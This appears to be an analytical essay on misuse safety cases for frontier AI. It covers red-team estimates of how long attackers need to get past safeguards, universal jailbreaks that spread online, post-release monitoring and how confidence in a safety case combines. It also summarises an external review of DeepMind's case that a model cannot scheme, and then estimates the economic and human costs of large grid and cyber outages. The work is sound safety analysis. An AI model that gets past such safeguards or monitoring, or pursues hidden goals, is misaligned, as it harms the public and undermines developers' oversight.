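The last row assumes that the group makes one attempt a year, that the model raises its chance of success from 10% to 20%, and that a success would cause 50 times the usual harm. Those figures are arbitrary, but nothing else in the calculation limits the harm from attackers the developer left out. The claim that only novices matter could therefore distort the estimate most. It is also hard to defend for attacks on infrastructure, where skilled groups short of staff may gain the most from a model.

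If the red team is too weak, the true risk could be as high as that of the unprotected model. In this example that is less than double the estimate, but only because the safeguards removed less than half of the added risk. If they had removed 99% of it, their failure would multiply the remaining risk by 100. The red team's ability is therefore the most important assumption in the calculation for a model that is safe enough to release only because of its safeguards.

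Clymer and colleagues also assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but think developers can compensate by using cautious figures. For cyberattacks, the developer would need a very cautious figure for the number of attempts, because Anthropic's misuse reports suggest that the number of attempts is what AI has increased most clearly.

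Test requests are also hard to choose for cyberattacks, because no set can represent all the routes to harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, because if testers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with anything worse. But for cyberattacks, such tasks include network administration, which developers deliberately let users ask about. Testers making these requests would face almost no delay, so the developer could not show that its safeguards reduce the risk at all.

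### Updating the estimate after release

Outsiders keep looking for weaknesses after release, so Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep testing for as long as the model is available, using whatever jailbreaks appear online. The developer pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block the known ones. The developer recalculates the risk as new test results change the measured delay.

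Suppose a technique that spreads online cuts the delay in the example from three months to one. The one-month attackers still run out of time. The six-month attackers have five months left after the delay, and their success rate rises to perhaps 3.3%. The two-year attackers have 23 months left, and their success rate rises to 14.7%. Expected successes rise from 1.0 to 1.23 a year, and the added harm rises from $4.4 million to $5.6 million. If the threshold is $5 million, the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

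In the safety case, the developer promises to do this within a month, a period that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary. They tested the one-month limit by simulating a release in which people start attacks at random times and a universal jailbreak then makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough.

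The three months come from the assumption that attacks take a long time. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. Some of the computer network breaches that Anthropic reported in 2026 took two or three hours. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers, which is unlikely if it is easy to find and use.

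Anthropic restored Fable 5 within a month, but the model was offline for all 19 days it took. The episode therefore does not show that Anthropic could have contained a dangerous jailbreak while people kept using the model.

Waiting for attacks would be a poor way to update the estimate. If successful attacks in the original example occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance of none in six months is 61% when the safeguards work as measured and 42% when they do not work at all. Six months without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards work, even if investigators could detect every success. Continued red teaming can reveal a failure before anyone is harmed.

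### How doubt spreads

A risk estimate can also be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose a developer estimates the added harm at $4.4 million a year, but there is a 10% chance that it has made a serious mistake and the true figure is $100 million a year. The expected harm is then about $14 million a year, of which $10 million comes from the possibility of a mistake.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how such doubts combine, using part of AISI's template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. In this part, the developer claims that it could respond to a new kind of AI-enabled attack within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to take the model offline.

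As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues assigned confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% to these three steps, and between 70% and 90% to each of four supporting assumptions. Multiplying all seven gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubts (100% minus each confidence level), which total 150% and leave no confidence in the claim. For the whole claim to reach 95%, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3%.

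The safety case for misuse has 11 claims at its lowest level. If each had a 95% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be only a 57% chance that all 11 were true. A claim can be false without pushing the risk over the threshold, but a developer that is fairly sure of each claim should still be much less sure of the conclusion.

Multiplying the claims' probabilities can make the combined confidence look too low. Barrett and colleagues note that the same team and budget may affect several steps, so the steps are not independent. If two claims each have a 90% chance of being true and can only fail together, the chance that both are true is 90%, not 81%. Shared weaknesses therefore raise the combined confidence in an argument that needs every claim to hold, although they make layered safeguards less reliable, since those need only one layer to work. Multiplication also gives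 more thorough arguments lower results, because each extra claim with any doubt reduces the total. The percentages are therefore more useful for finding the weakest claims than for deciding whether to release a model.

Developers rely on monitoring after release to catch attacks they could not foresee, but they can't be confident that it will detect a kind of attack nobody has seen before. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that an attack does less damage if monitoring misses it.

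### Criticism from safety engineers and reviewers

Industries that have used safety cases for decades know the danger of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for AI could become the same kind of formality. They connect this danger with the alignment researcher Greenblatt's argument that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence, provided the work begins early in development.

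The method of Clymer and colleagues partly meets this standard. It requires testing to continue after release, and the developer can be forced to act on new results. But it starts from a finished model with dangerous abilities, so the developer never has to justify training a model with those abilities.

A fixed threshold is also less strict than British safety regulation, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means a company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer that estimated its remaining risk at $4.4 million could stop reducing it if the threshold were $5 million, but the British principle would still require an identity check that cost $50,000 a year and prevented $1 million in harm.

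The risk threshold may have little justification. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a worked safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000, but lists the lack of any derivation for that number among its unresolved doubts. Clymer and colleagues likewise leave each developer to convert verbal risk levels into numbers. Even a careful estimate that falls below an arbitrary threshold does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

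Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a developer overlooks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden goals of its own). The reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original is inadequate. In one, they argue that the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, and that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes release.

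Ten red-team testers who know the same techniques provide less evidence than ten with different backgrounds, because their results are less independent. If all the testers miss a weakness, averaging their results won't reveal it. The objection to behavioural tests is weaker for red teams, because they measure how long people take to get past the safeguards, which is what matters. The objection still applies to weaknesses that no tester has found.

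### Has any developer published such a case?

By early December 2026, no frontier developer appeared to have published a complete safety case for misuse with an estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers a similar subject but describes a process. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move from research to staff use and then to release. It attacks its most advanced models with automated tools before release and has outsiders test the most capable ones. After release, AI agents and people look for misuse across accounts, and OpenAI investigates any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm.

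These measures could provide much of the evidence for a safety case. To turn them into an estimate of remaining risk, OpenAI would also have to state how long attackers need to evade the safeguards, how many people are likely to try, and how much harm they could do.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover training runs, including how to investigate models that behave in unintended ways, but not misuse by customers. Google DeepMind's safety case was about scheming. Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and Anthropic both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, though the frameworks are not safety cases themselves.

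Safety engineers also expect a named "risk owner" to decide whether to accept the risk that remains. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns this decision to the company's leaders, who can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and are overseen by a board committee. The framework gives no figure for how much risk they may accept.

Developers already have some of the missing figures. Anthropic, for example, could publish how many harmful requests testers got Fable 5 to fulfill and how long each one took. It would be much harder to find out how long people who want to attack a water utility keep trying. That figure matters because, in the example above, the most persistent 5% of attempts account for most of the remaining risk.

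## What do large outages cost an economy?

Expected annual harm depends on both how often attacks succeed and how much each successful attack costs. No cyberattack has yet blacked out a large region, so researchers estimate the cost from blackouts with other causes and from cyberattacks that halted companies' operations. Published estimates for the same event can differ by a factor of ten or more, mainly because they count different things. The methods below estimate economic losses and exclude deaths.

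| Method | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value of lost load | Each missing unit of electricity, at a fixed value to users | Wrecked equipment, and changes in cost as the outage lengthens |
| Lost output | Goods and services that people did not make or buy | Spoiled stock, repairs and discomfort |
| Input-output models | Lost output, plus effects on suppliers and customers | Backup generators, substitutes and catching up later |
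| Insured losses | Claims that insurance policies cover | Everything uninsured |
| Company accounts | One company's lost profit and repairs | Its suppliers and customers, and its rivals' gains |

### The value of missing electricity

The value of lost load is the estimated cost to users of each unit of electricity they wanted but did not get. If 10 gigawatts of demand goes unmet for 24 hours, users go without 240,000 megawatt-hours. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the cost is $2.4 billion.

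The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was about this size. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. If supply returned at a steady rate, users went without roughly 240,000 megawatt-hours of electricity.

Cyberattacks on grids have caused far smaller outages. The 2016 attack in Kyiv cut 200 megawatts for an hour and a quarter, which at the same value per megawatt-hour cost at most $2.5 million, or about a thousandth as much. In SaferAI's scenario for a large American utility, about 1 million customers lose power. If each uses 3.5 kilowatts, a day without power would cost $840 million at that value.

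The estimated cost of an outage depends on the value assigned to each megawatt-hour of lost electricity. For the Texas blackout of February 2021, *Cost of Texas' 2021 deep freeze justifies weatherization* (Golding, Kumar and Mertens) estimates that firms produce $6,733 worth of output with each megawatt-hour. For households it uses $117.60, or about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is close to the ordinary retail price. A family without heating in a deep freeze would have paid far more than that to keep the power on, so the paper's total of $4.3 billion probably understates the cost to households.

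ICF Consulting estimated the cost of the August 2003 North American blackout from what customers would pay to avoid losing power. It assumed they would pay 80 to 120 times the retail price, or about $7,400 to $11,200 per megawatt-hour. ICF based this multiple partly on a study of the 1977 New York blackout, in which indirect losses were about five times the direct ones.

### Lost output and catching up

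Spanish households spent 34% less than usual on the day of the Iberian blackout but made up about half of the difference over the next two days, according to bank records analysed in CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail*. The paper puts the net loss at under €400 million, assuming that industry, exports and public services lost nothing.

Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, gave a similar figure two days after the blackout. Card purchases fell by 55%, or about €400 million, but were €100 million above normal the next day, according to La Moncloa's *Consejo de Ministros* (2025). Cuerpo noted that this left out industrial production and spoiled goods. The government estimated total losses at up to €800 million, according to Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025).

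Other estimates were higher. Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reports that the employers' group CEOE expected a loss of €1.6 billion. CEOE pointed to damaged industrial ovens and to refineries that might need a week or more to resume full operation. The investment bank RBC, cited by EPRINC (2025), put the cost at €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion.

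RBC's upper figure, equal to $5.11 billion, is hard to believe because Spain's whole economy produces about $4.7 billion a day and the power did not fail until after midday. A loss between €0.8 billion and €1.6 billion for Spain alone is easier to defend. A value of $10,000 per megawatt-hour would put the Spanish share at about €1.8 billion, so it looks slightly high for a one-day outage after which people could catch up.

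Early estimates can also miss the recovery. *The April 28 blackout in daily sales*, from Spain's tax agency (Agencia Tributaria), shows that companies issued more invoices than usual the day after the blackout. A week later, as late records arrived, the agency revised its sales figures for both days slightly upwards.

### How losses spread between industries

When a car factory stops, its suppliers lose orders and its dealers run out of cars. Input-output models estimate these effects from a table of what each industry buys from the others. The standard version is x = (I − A)⁻¹F, where x is each industry's total output, I is the identity matrix, A is what each industry needs from the others per dollar of output, and F is what final customers buy.

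Suppose power companies buy $0.30 of gas for every dollar of electricity they sell, and gas companies buy $0.10 of electricity for every dollar of gas they sell. If customers buy $100 million less electricity, power companies buy $30 million less gas, gas companies then buy $3 million less electricity, and so on. In total, electricity output falls by about $103 million and gas output by about $31 million.

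*Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2025) applied three such models to the Texas blackout, each with three measures of the initial loss: households without power, electricity not delivered, and the dimming of night lights in satellite images. The nine results ranged from about $0.1 billion to $16.8 billion. The choice of measure changed the result by up to a factor of three, and the choice of model by a factor of about 130.

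The highest results come from assuming that if the electricity supply falls by 5%, every industry's output falls by 5%. This is a reasonable approximation for a short outage, but it ignores backup generators. The lowest results come from counting only the effects on industries further up the supply chain. The average of the nine results is $4.2 billion, close to the $4.3 billion that Golding and colleagues estimated. The match means little, because none of the nine is within $1.5 billion of that average.

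Most of these models also assume that companies cannot switch suppliers or make up lost production. Earlier research cited by Sprintson and Oughton found that such models overestimated losses by 41% in some cases and nearly 70% in others.

### Counting a loss twice

The results of these methods overlap, so adding them together would count some losses twice. Golding and colleagues derived the value of lost load for firms from lost output, so their total already includes lost output. ICF's value already includes knock-on losses, which an input-output model also estimates.

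Adding up lost sales causes a similar error. If a bakery loses $10,000 in bread sales, and the mill that supplies it loses $4,000 because the bakery orders no flour, lost sales total $14,000. The economy has lost only $10,000 worth of bread, because the price of the bread includes the flour.

Models of an outage's effects on suppliers and models of its effects on customers both include the direct loss, so adding their totals counts that loss twice. Suppose a direct loss of $100 million grows to $130 million with the effects on suppliers and to $150 million with the effects on customers. Adding the two totals gives $280 million, but the combined loss is $180 million. Sprintson and Oughton avoid this error by separating out the direct loss before they add the rest.

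An insurance payment moves a loss from the victim to the insurer without creating a new one. In Texas, the $10 billion to $20 billion in insured losses was part of the total. When customers buy from a competitor instead, the victim's lost sales are not a loss to the economy as a whole.

Equipment damage can usually be added to the value of lost load without double counting, because that value covers the cost of going without electricity but not the cost of replacing a wrecked transformer. Adding spoiled food may count it twice, because some estimates of the value of lost load already include it.

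### Why the cost per hour changes

Some outage costs arise as soon as the power fails, such as a ruined batch of steel or a crashed production line. Others come later, when food spoils, generators run out of fuel and warehouses empty. A flat value per megawatt-hour of lost electricity misses this difference because it counts the fortieth hour of an outage the same as the first.

Suppose a power cut immediately costs a factory $1 million in ruined goods, and then $100,000 an hour in lost production. The factory can later use overtime to make up 80% of the production it loses in the first 24 hours, but none of what it loses after that, because its workers can't work any more overtime.

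| Length of outage | Total cost | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $1.02 million | $1.02 million |
| 24 hours | $1.48 million | $62,000 |
| 72 hours | $6.28 million | $87,000 |

The average falls at first and then rises. It could fall again in a longer outage if the factory hired generators or moved its work elsewhere, but there is little evidence on outages lasting several weeks across a large region.

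Costs also vary greatly between customers. *The Economic Impacts of the August 2003 Blackout* (2004), by ELCON, a group representing large electricity users, cites a survey in which 24% of businesses lost more than $50,000 per hour of downtime and 4% lost more than $1 million. An attacker who targeted the customers with the highest losses could do much more economic harm than an accident that cut off the same amount of power at random.

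### What past events cost

None of the three large blackouts in the table was caused by a cyberattack. The 2003 blackout began with computer and power line failures in Ohio, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). In Texas, cold disabled power plants and gas supplies, and power cuts to gas facilities then reduced the plants' fuel further. In the Iberian blackout, rapid voltage increases disconnected one generator after another, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The association's chair said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, The Sun Malaysia reported.

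The costs are in the money of the time, without adjustment for inflation.

| Event | Cause | Affected | Duration | Cost and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | Accident | About 50 million people | Up to 4 days in the US; rolling cuts for over a week in Ontario | $4–10 billion in the US (range of estimates); $6.8–10.3 billion (value of lost load) |
| Texas, February 2021 | Extreme cold | Over 11 million people | 70.5 hours | $4.3 billion (value of lost load); $0.1–16.8 billion (input-output models); $80–130 billion (freeze and outage together) |
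| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Accident | Nearly 60 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal, 16 or 17 in Spain | Spain only: under €0.4 billion (household spending), €1.6 billion (employers' estimate); €2.25–4.5 billion (RBC) |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | **Attack** with malicious software | Companies worldwide | Days to weeks | About $10 billion (White House estimate) |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Accident: a faulty update | About 8.5 million Windows computers | Hours to days | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies (insurance model) |
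| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | **Attack** on a carmaker | Over 5,000 organisations | 5 weeks without production | £1.6–2.1 billion (lost business, recovery and supply chain) |

The 2003 and Texas blackouts cut off similar amounts of electricity, about 919,000 and 987,000 megawatt-hours, yet the highest cost estimate for Texas is more than ten times the highest for 2003. The Texas figure includes damage from the cold itself and damage to homes and water supplies. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021) cites a survey in which 49% of Texans reported disruption to their water service. A blackout in mild weather would have avoided much of this damage, but attackers can wait for cold weather, and the December 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites took place during severe cold.

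The choice of loss estimate affects how much prevention appears worthwhile. Golding and colleagues assume that Texas has such a freeze once a decade, so a loss of $4.3 billion justifies spending up to $430 million a year to prevent another. With a loss of $100 billion, the limit would be $10 billion a year. The first limit is too low if protecting the grid also prevents frozen homes and burst pipes. The second includes damage that the cold would have done even if the grid had kept working.

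### Attacks and failures in shared software

NotPetya was malicious software that spread from a small Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world. Britain and the United States attributed it to Russia, which denied responsibility. The shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, according to Fortune (2018). Six of the largest victims, including Maersk, the drug company Merck and the delivery company FedEx, reported combined losses of about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the White House's total.

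Company accounts may miss much of the harm from a large cyberattack. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that the disruption from NotPetya spread from its direct victims to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Victims' own figures can also change. FedEx first disclosed $300 million, but Verisk, an insurance data company, found an economic impact of about $1 billion.

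On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software that crashed Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. The company withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. That estimate leaves out smaller companies and those based in other countries, so the full cost was probably higher.

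The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover cost about as much as the hypothetical day without 10 gigawatts of power. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates cyber incidents, put the loss at £1.9 billion (Wells, 2025), or about $2.5 billion (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). The company will bear over half of the cost, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, so the loss spread less than NotPetya's did. One likely reason is that many more businesses depend on a shipping line than on a single carmaker.

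### Modelled extremes

The best-known scenario of a cyberattack on a power grid is "Business Blackout", which the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published in 2015. In it, attackers damage 50 generators, according to SecurityWeek, and leave 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington DC without power. Lloyd's (2015) estimates that this would cost the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

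The lower figure is about $2,600 for each person who loses power, compared with $80 to $200 in the US estimates for 2003. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that attackers damage equipment, which keeps some areas without power for weeks.

The value of lost load can be used to roughly check these loss estimates. If people in the scenario each use as much power as those in the 2003 blackout did, 93 million of them need about 115 gigawatts. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, a day without that power costs $27.6 billion. A loss of $243 billion therefore equals nearly nine days without power for all 93 million people, and $1 trillion equals about 36 days. No cyberattack has caused an outage close to this scale in any country.

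Cambridge Judge Business School's *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015) describes a cyber attack on the U.S. power grid as improbable but technically possible. In the most extreme version, insured losses are $71.1 billion, about 7% of the total. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid could cost economy $1 trillion*, the report places the scenario within the once-in-200-years probability for which insurers should prepare. If an attack costing $243 billion had a 1 in 200 chance each year, its expected harm would be about $1.2 billion a year. But insurers use such scenarios to test whether they could pay the claims, so the probability is much weaker evidence than the account of how the losses would arise.

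Later scenarios focus on shared services. In 2017, Lloyd's and the analysis company Cyence examined an attack on a cloud provider, which rents computing to other companies. The central estimate of the loss from an extreme event was about $53 billion, and Fortune (2017) reports a maximum of $121.4 billion. In a 2023 Lloyd's scenario, attackers disrupt a major payments system and the world loses $3.5 trillion over five years. That is less than 1% of world output over that period, but 350 times the White House's estimate for NotPetya.

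The largest cost estimates assume that the failure lasts for weeks or affects most of an economy, and that people find few workarounds. The cloud and payments scenarios also depend on how many businesses rely on a single provider with no alternative. Spain's quick recovery and the many companies that NotPetya did not reach are reasons to doubt the highest estimates, but they are weaker evidence about an attack that destroys equipment, since neither event left a country facing months of repairs.

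### What changes when the cause is an attack

Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order, so replacing a destroyed one can take many months. Suppose an attack destroys equipment that supplies 1 gigawatt of demand, and the utility takes 60 days to replace it. With no other supply, the loss would be $14.4 billion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour, six times the loss from the one-day, 10-gigawatt outage. If the utility could meet three-quarters of the demand by rerouting power and hiring generators, the loss would still be $3.6 billion. Spare equipment can therefore reduce the harm from an attack, even if it doesn't help prevent one.

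Repeated attacks leave less time to catch up. The factory in the earlier example loses only $1.48 million in a one-day outage because it makes up most of the lost production with overtime. If another outage comes before it can work that overtime, it loses up to $3.4 million per outage.

The fear of another attack can be costly too. ICF simulated an attack on California's grid and estimated the damage at about $18 billion. The largest losses were in tourism, because people avoided travelling even after power returned. That result depends on an assumption about how frightened people would be, but even an accident can make a grid operator more cautious. Daví-Arderius and Graf (2026), in *Iberian Peninsula Blackout*, found that the Spanish operator bought more gas-fired power after the 2025 blackout and cut back expected wind and solar output, which raised costs. The one-day estimates for that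 blackout exclude these added costs.

Shared software can cause failures in many places on the same day, which makes recovery harder in ways that a flat value per megawatt-hour doesn't capture. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, ten regions that each lose 1 gigawatt for a day lose $2.4 billion in total, whether the outages happen in ten different weeks or a flaw in the same controller causes them all at once. When the outages are spread out, each region can borrow repair crews and spare parts from the others, and companies can buy from suppliers that still have power. That help is much harder to find when all ten regions lose power together.

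## How many people do large outages injure or kill?

Economic estimates omit most of an outage's effects on health. Researchers attribute about 90 deaths to the New York City blackout of August 2003, roughly 700 to the Texas freeze and blackout of February 2021, and around 3,000 to Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017 and left large parts of it without power for months. Official counts are often several times lower, because many of these deaths look like ordinary deaths from heart or lung disease. None of these outages was caused by an attack, so the most direct evidence on deaths from cyberattacks comes from ransomware attacks on hospitals.

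### How an outage kills

Almost 70% of people on the main Texas grid lost power in the 2021 storm, for an average of 42 hours, according to a survey reported by The Texas Tribune (2021). The state health department linked 246 deaths to the storm, and Insurance Journal (2022) breaks them down by cause.

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Extreme cold | 161 |
| Existing illness made worse, for example by missed dialysis or lost oxygen | 25 |
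| Road accidents | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

Carbon monoxide kills when people run generators, grills or car engines in enclosed spaces to get power or heat. It is a danger in mild weather too. Carbon monoxide and fires caused four of the eight deaths officials reported after the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

In hot weather, an outage stops fans and air conditioning. New York was in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C) when its power failed in 2003. Outages also stop home medical equipment. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses such equipment, and the share is nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods. *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout on the New York City Healthcare Delivery System*, by Prezant, Clair and colleagues, traced a rise in emergency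 calls during the 2003 blackout to failed breathing devices.

Emergency help can also arrive too late during an outage. In Texas, hospitals on emergency power admitted patients more slowly, which tied up the ambulances waiting outside. Neighbouring cities could not send crews because the storm had hit them too.

Loss of safe water is the least understood of these dangers. In New York, the 2003 outage stopped the pumps that supply drinking water to buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. The Texas count has no category for unsafe water, so it helps little in estimating how many people an attack on a water utility might kill.

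The main studies count deaths but give no total for injuries, though there were certainly many. In New York in 2003, hospital admissions for breathing problems rose above predicted levels, and rescuers freed people from lifts about 800 times.

### Deaths that no certificate mentions

An 80-year-old Texan drove to his dialysis appointment during the 2021 blackout, found the clinic closed because it had no power, and died in his freezing home the next morning. BuzzFeed News reports that his death certificate gave heart disease as the cause, so his death was not recorded as storm-related.

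Texas counts a death in a storm's toll only when a medical certifier has verified the link to the storm (FOX 4, *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm*). Only about a dozen of the state's 254 counties have a medical examiner's office. In the others, elected officials who need no medical training confirm the cause of death. Even a trained examiner can miss the link. Galveston County's chief examiner changed the cause of one woman's death from heart failure to the storm after a reporter told the examiner that the woman's oxygen supply had been off for 18 hours.

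Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected for a given place and time of year, and they can be calculated without knowing why each person died. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's daily mortality monitoring system, whose statistical model predicted 3,483 deaths over the three days that began with the blackout. Registries recorded 3,630, an excess of 147.

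Deaths vary from day to day for many reasons, so the 95% range around that figure runs from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. The excess was the twelfth highest of 162 comparable days, so about one ordinary day in 14 begins a three-day period with at least as many extra deaths. With a margin of about 180 deaths either way, an outage could kill 100 people across Spain without showing up clearly in the death counts.

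The method doesn't work for small attacks. In the town of 80,000 from the first example, about eight people would die in any four days, and the number would reach 11 or more by chance nearly one time in five. If the loss of water killed three people, investigators could show it only by examining each death.

### What the studies found

The rates in the last column use approximate populations.

| Outage | Official count | Excess deaths (95% range) | Period of the estimate | Excess per million residents |
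|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | not given | about 90 | 2 days | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 246 | 702 (426 to 978) | 1 week | 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 64 at first | 2,975 | about 6 months | 900 |
| Spain, 2025 | 7 | 167 (28 to 300) | 3 days | 3 |
| Portugal, 2025 | 1 | 6 (−65 to 73) | 3 days | no clear excess |

*Lights Out* modelled daily deaths in New York from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends, and then estimated how far deaths on the blackout days departed from the usual pattern. Accidental deaths rose by 122% (range 28% to 287%) and other deaths by 25% (12% to 41%). Accidents normally cause few deaths, so most of the 90 extra deaths were probably from illness, despite the smaller percentage rise. If the blackout had merely brought deaths forward by a few days, deaths would have dipped afterwards, but they stayed slightly high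 for the rest of August.

The Texas estimate comes from BuzzFeed News, which had three independent experts review its analysis. It covers the single week with the worst outages and excludes deaths from COVID-19. One of the reviewers, the statistician Ariel Karlinsky, later calculated 814, which he called "very, very preliminary", according to KUT (2022). The health department replied, correctly, that such estimates are a statistical exercise, whereas its own number is a count. But that count depends on what families happened to tell an examiner, so being a count does not make it more accurate. More than 200 of the extra deaths that week were from heart disease.

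Estimates of how many people Hurricane Maria killed in Puerto Rico depend heavily on the method. Officials first reported 64 deaths. The island had not adopted the US protocol for certifying disaster-related deaths, according to *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*. A study commissioned by the government raised the count to 2,975, which is now the official toll. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* used a household survey and estimated 4,645 deaths by the end of December 2017, with a range from 793 to 8,498.

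The survey's range is wide because the sample was fairly small, and it includes 2,975, so the two results do not conflict. Both methods can miss deaths. A survey misses people who lived alone and died, because nobody is left to answer. A comparison with expected deaths gives too low a figure if it ignores people who left. For example, if an island normally has 2,500 deaths a month and 5% of its residents move away, the expected number falls to about 2,375. With 3,000 recorded deaths, the excess is then about 625, but an analyst who ignored the departures would report 500. A later review that took migration into account suggested 3,000 to 3,500 deaths, which is probably the best range available.

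The Iberian figures in the table come from Konstantinoudis and Riou's *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (2026). They tested three models on deaths from 2010 to 2024 and used the most accurate one to predict deaths without the blackout. Their estimate for Spain is close to the 147 from the monitoring system, but its range excludes zero. Over the whole week, however, the estimated excess falls to 72, with a range from −202 to 319. The blackout may have killed very frail people who would have died within days anyway, but the weekly range also includes the full 167, so it cannot show whether this happened.

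These differences could affect whether an attack exceeds California's legal threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Iberian blackout is far below that threshold by the official death count, but probably above it by the estimate of excess deaths.

### Separating the outage from the weather

The number of deaths an outage causes is the difference between deaths with and without power in the same weather. Suppose a cold spell alone would kill 20 people in a region, an outage in mild weather would kill 10, and the two together would kill 100. The outage would then cause 80 deaths during the cold spell, so an attacker who waited for the cold would kill eight times as many people as in mild weather.

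Anderson and Bell's model subtracts the deaths that hot weather normally causes when the power is on. It still counts deaths that occurred because the outage cut off air conditioning during the heat, which is right for measuring the harm of that outage. But the data include only one blackout, so the model cannot estimate how many of the 90 people would have died if the power had failed on a cool day.

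The best evidence for Texas is a comparison with neighbouring states, where the same storm brought severe cold but most people kept their power. Those states had no similar spike in deaths. Karlinsky told HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022) that the outage therefore probably caused most of the excess deaths in Texas. This is a reasonable inference, although the cold and housing quality were not identical across state lines. Some of the deaths clearly had other causes, such as crashes on icy roads.

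Comparing nursing homes in the same storm better isolates the outage's effect. In Texas, 231 of 1,174 homes lost power or water, and *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* associates the loss with a mortality rate 0.13 percentage points higher (range 0.03 to 0.23). In Florida after Hurricane Irma, *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found about 25% more deaths within seven days in homes that lost power, and about 10% more within 30 days. The storm may have been stronger where the power failed, so it may have caused some of these extra deaths in other ways.

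Nobody can say with much confidence how many of the deaths in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria the power outage caused, as opposed to the storm's other damage. Kishore and Marqués attribute a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted health care, but blocked roads and damaged clinics, as well as the lack of electricity, delayed care.

### Who is most exposed, and when

Old people die in the largest numbers. In Texas, 125 of those who died of hypothermia were 60 or older. Women over 84 accounted for 98 of the 167 excess deaths that Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated for Spain. But García-García and colleagues found the clearest rise at ages 65 to 84, so it is uncertain which older age group is most affected. Poverty adds to the danger, since the New York neighbourhoods with the most home medical equipment also tend to be the poorest.

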